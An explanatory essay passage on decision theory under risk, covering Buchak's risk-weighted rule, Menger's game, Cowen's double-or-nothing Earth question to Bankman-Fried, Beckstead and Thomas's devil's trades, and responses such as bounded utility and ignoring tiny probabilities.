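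On another view, utilities are just the numbers that represent a person's choices. They already include her caution, so a large spread gives her no further reason to refuse such a bet. On a different view, she can add regret or the riskiness of the choice to the description of the outcomes. She may then refuse a bet that raises her average wealth, but she has to decide how bad the regret or riskiness is and apply the same figure to her other choices.

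Buchak's rule also gives people with linear utility a reason to diversify, which expected utility does not. Samuelson proved that every uneven division of interchangeable risks is the equal division plus noise. A person with a convex risk function and linear or concave utility dislikes this noise, so equal shares are best for her too. The table shows what Sempronius's goods are worth under the two theories.

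| Ships | Expected utility, logarithmic | Buchak's rule, linear utility and r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,751 | 6,480 |
| 2 | 7,033 | 6,545 |
| 4 | 7,128 | 6,642 |
| 10 | 7,173 | 6,799 |

Under expected utility, the second ship brings most of the benefit, and after the first few ships the risk premium falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of ships. Under the squared rule it falls more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With ten ships the premium is still 401 ducats, compared with 27 for someone with logarithmic utility. A merchant who dislikes risk in this way should therefore keep dividing his goods among more ships long after Bernoulli's merchant would have stopped, provided the extra ships are cheap.

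Thoma's argument applies here too. If the cargo is one of hundreds he will send in his life, and he plans for all of them together, his risk is already spread across the voyages and he gains little by dividing any one cargo. If the cargo is most of his fortune, he has good reason to divide it.

Redescribing the outcomes can have the opposite effect. If Sempronius dreads losing any ship at all, that dread is a reason not to divide his goods, just as damage to his reputation would be. If the dread is strong enough, he should load everything on one ship.

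## Very small chances of very large prizes

Concave utility lowers the price a person should pay for a gamble, and Buchak's rule can lower it further. Neither stops her from giving up nearly everything for a remote chance of a prize if the prize can be as large as we like. Within expected utility theory, the only way to prevent this is to limit how good a prize can be.

Suppose a woman with $100,000 can buy a one-in-a-million chance of a prize. The table shows the most she should pay.

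| Utility function | Prize of $1 quadrillion | Prize as large as we like |
|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| √x | $19,000 | $100,000 |
| log x | $2.30 | Anything short of $100,000 |
| −1/x | 10 cents | 10 cents |

With logarithmic utility, she should not give up much of her wealth for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize that someone could really pay. To justify giving up half, the prize would have to multiply her wealth by 2^999,999, a number with about 300,000 digits. But whatever share she is asked to give up, short of all of it, some prize would be large enough. If her utility is instead −1/x, where x is her wealth, it is now −0.00001 and no fortune can raise it above zero, so she should pay no more than a millionth of her wealth for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize.

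### Menger's game

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger used a version of the St. Petersburg game with faster-growing prizes to show that logarithmic utility does not remove the paradox. In a simple form of his game, a player receives e^(2ⁿ) dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n, where e is about 2.718.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Logarithm of the prize | Contribution to expected utility |
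|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $7.39 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $54.60 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2,981 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8.9 million | 16 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $79 trillion | 32 | 1 |

Every possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit. A person with logarithmic utility should prefer this game to any sure sum, even a trillion dollars, although she has a 15 in 16 chance of winning less than $9 million.

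The same trick works against every utility function that has no upper limit. We only have to choose the nth prize so that its utility is at least 2ⁿ. If utility can never exceed some number B, no such prizes exist, and the expected utility of any game is at most B. Bounded utility, meaning utility with such a limit, is therefore the only kind that blocks every game of this type. (Guarding against games with ever larger losses requires a lower limit too.)

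Peters (2011) objects that Menger left out the price of the ticket. With logarithmic utility, the player would never pay so much that heads on the first toss could ruin her. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger's argument is about the sure prize she would give up to play, and giving up that prize takes nothing from what she already owns. She would choose a turn over a gift of a trillion dollars, even though she would not pay a trillion dollars of her own for one.

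Even the limit on the ticket price offers little protection, because it equals the player's wealth plus the smallest prize. Under the rule, a woman with $100,000 should pay all of it for a single turn, though half the time she would get back $7.39. Peters grants that real people would be unwise to follow the rule here, since it assumes that they can play the game repeatedly.

Shapley (1972) argues in *The Petersburg Paradox* that no rational person would believe the promise of such prizes. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the expected utility stays infinite if the player thinks there is any chance the promise will be kept. The prizes could also be days of happiness instead of money, and these may not become less valuable as they add up.

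The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as stated earlier covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes, and it allows unbounded utility. If we extend the axioms to endless games, the continuity axiom rules out unbounded utility, because someone with unbounded utility would give up a sure $2 for any chance, however small, of playing Menger's game and $1 otherwise. Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

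### Doubling the Earth at 51 per cent

Unbounded utility can also lead to near-certain disaster in a game with a finite number of rounds. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then running the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about such a game (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022).

Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, someone who judges outcomes by their total happiness. He felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise the second might not double the value. Cowen then suggested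 that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. "Well, not necessarily," Bankman-Fried answered. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He never said outright that he would keep playing, but he didn't name a point at which he would stop.

| Rounds | Average number of Earths | Number if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
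| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.24 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6 in 10³⁰ |

If each additional Earth is as good as the last, playing one more round always raises the expected value by 2 per cent. No plan is best, because stopping a round later is better than any planned stopping point, and never stopping is certain to end in nothing.

Under expected utility theory alone, a person should play the first round only if two Earths are at least 1.96 times as good as one, counting no Earths as zero. If utility is a power of the number of Earths, a person with relative risk aversion of 0.03 would refuse, and that is less risk aversion than Tomasik's nearly linear guess about his own donations implied. Bankman-Fried's answer follows from the further claim that value is linear in the number of Earths, which is not one of the theory's axioms. His worry that the Earths might interact was a worry about that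 claim.

With a slightly concave utility function, the same problem still arises for larger prizes. Someone with square-root utility refuses a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth but should accept the same chance of quadrupling it, round after round. Buchak's squared rule gives the same two answers for someone with linear utility.

A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. His conviction tells us little about the hypothetical game, since lying to customers is different from accepting a risky bet. After FTX collapsed, Constantin asked in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* whether people should reject linear utility of money or formal decision methods altogether, and did not want to abandon probabilities or calculated risks. The arithmetic above supports the milder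 response of rejecting only linear utility.

### The devil's trades

A 49 per cent risk of losing everything is alarming even once. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a series of trades with much smaller risks that each look like an excellent deal. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent.

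| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹'⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

If she makes all 50,000 trades, she will almost certainly die at once. But if every ticket is better than the one before, and her preferences are transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

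Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if a large enough finite prize can make a tiny chance of it better than a sure good, however tiny the chance and however great the good. They call a theory timid if at some point no prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it. If a theory is not timid, a chain of trades like the devil's can reach any probability we choose, so the theory must be reckless unless it denies transitivity, which they are not inclined to do.

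As an example of timidity, suppose the woman values y more years at y/(y + 100). A hundred years are then worth ½, and no number of years is worth as much as 1. She should make the first five trades, which give her a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. She should then refuse to take an extra 0.1 per cent risk for a million years, or for any larger number, because 100,000 years are already worth 0.999001 and a 0.999 chance of something worth less than 1 is worth less than 0.999.

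### Putting a limit on utility

A limit on utility is easy to accept for a person's own money, and Cramer's first solution to the St. Petersburg game used one. It is less clear that a limit applies to years of life, though someone might eventually run out of things worth doing. A limit is hardest to defend when the prize is other people's lives, because the millionth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

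The main problem with a timid theory is that distant events we can't affect may change what we ought to do. Suppose one option has a 10 per cent chance of saving a million people and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of saving 1,000, and the two never succeed together. The first is plainly better. Now suppose that whenever the first would succeed, 1,000 people in another galaxy also survive, whatever we choose. If we count them, the first option gives a 10 per cent chance that 1,001,000 people survive, and the second gives a 10.01 per cent chance that 1,000 do. For some numbers of this kind, a timid theory implies that the first option is no better than the second. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, and it is hard to see why strangers in another galaxy should matter to the choice.

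Bounded utility can also make people extremely cautious even when no probabilities are small. Suppose a fair coin gives the dying woman 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She can raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if she accepts a second hour of misery on tails. If an hour of misery is as bad as an hour of happiness is good, the second hour lowers her utility about a hundred times as much as the extra years would raise it, so she should refuse.

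The limit must be fairly low to give much protection. If value is linear up to 1,000 Earths and flat after that, a player of Cowen's game should stop at 512 Earths, because a 51 per cent chance of reaching the limit is worth only 510. Her chance of winning the nine rounds needed to get to 512 is 0.23 per cent. Kosonen also warns in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high limit can still lead to choices that seem fanatical.

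### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people should ignore any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which was about 1 in 10,000. Under this rule, only the first 13 tosses of the original St. Petersburg game would count, so the game would be worth about 6.5 ducats to someone with linear utility.

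The most obvious difficulty with ignoring very small probabilities is that probabilities depend on how finely we describe what might happen. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a person who ignored every outcome that improbable would ignore every possible order. Small risks also accumulate. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every day for forty years has about a 52 per cent chance of dying from it.

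The philosopher Nicholas Smith answers the second difficulty by letting the threshold vary from one decision to another. But he argues only that people may ignore small enough probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his argument does not make it irrational to consider them and pay a fortune for the game.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the extremes of a gamble. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a person ignores the best and worst 1 in 10,000 of the possibilities, except to break ties. This avoids the problem with the pack of cards, but it makes the exact threshold matter a great deal. Saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

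The rule also gives little protection. If each year of life is equally good, a woman who uses Buffon's threshold should make 9,205 of the devil's trades, which leaves her about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. The rule may not help at all in Cowen's game, because a player who considers one round at a time faces a 51 per cent chance of success and a 49 per cent chance of disaster, and neither is small enough to ignore.

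### Accepting the gamble

Some people may prefer to accept that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a sure good. They can point out that nobody can picture 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, so our sense that the last ticket is worthless may be unreliable. They also don't have to explain why distant strangers should affect a decision.

Someone who accepts a near-certain loss for a very small chance of a very large prize is easy to exploit. Kosonen discusses Nick Bostrom's example of a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to deliver a thousand quadrillion happy days by magic. If the buyer thinks the promise too unlikely, the stranger can promise more days. She can resist if her confidence in him falls at least as fast as his promises grow, but that protection comes from her beliefs rather than her utility function.

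Endless games cause a deeper problem. Suppose she owns a turn at a St. Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility, plus a guaranteed extra unit. Any result will be finite, but a new turn at the ordinary game has infinite expected utility, so once she learns her result she will pay $100 to swap it for a new turn. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 now to commit herself to keeping what she has, although she could keep it for nothing by refusing the swap. Kosonen adds that it is debatable whether such infinite cases should count against a principle for finite ones.

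The problem is worse when the prize is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that must divide its resources between building a utopia and researching a way to achieve something infinitely good. If its people accept every gamble of this kind, they will keep spending nearly everything on the research, even as the evidence against it grows, unless they become completely certain that it will fail.

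Bounded utility is the easiest of these options to accept for decisions about one's own money. It requires only that extra wealth adds almost nothing to a life beyond some point, and several of the concave functions economists already use have this property. The choice is much harder when other people's lives are at stake. A donor who rejects a limit on the value of lives must accept either an arbitrary threshold or some bets that will almost certainly save no one.
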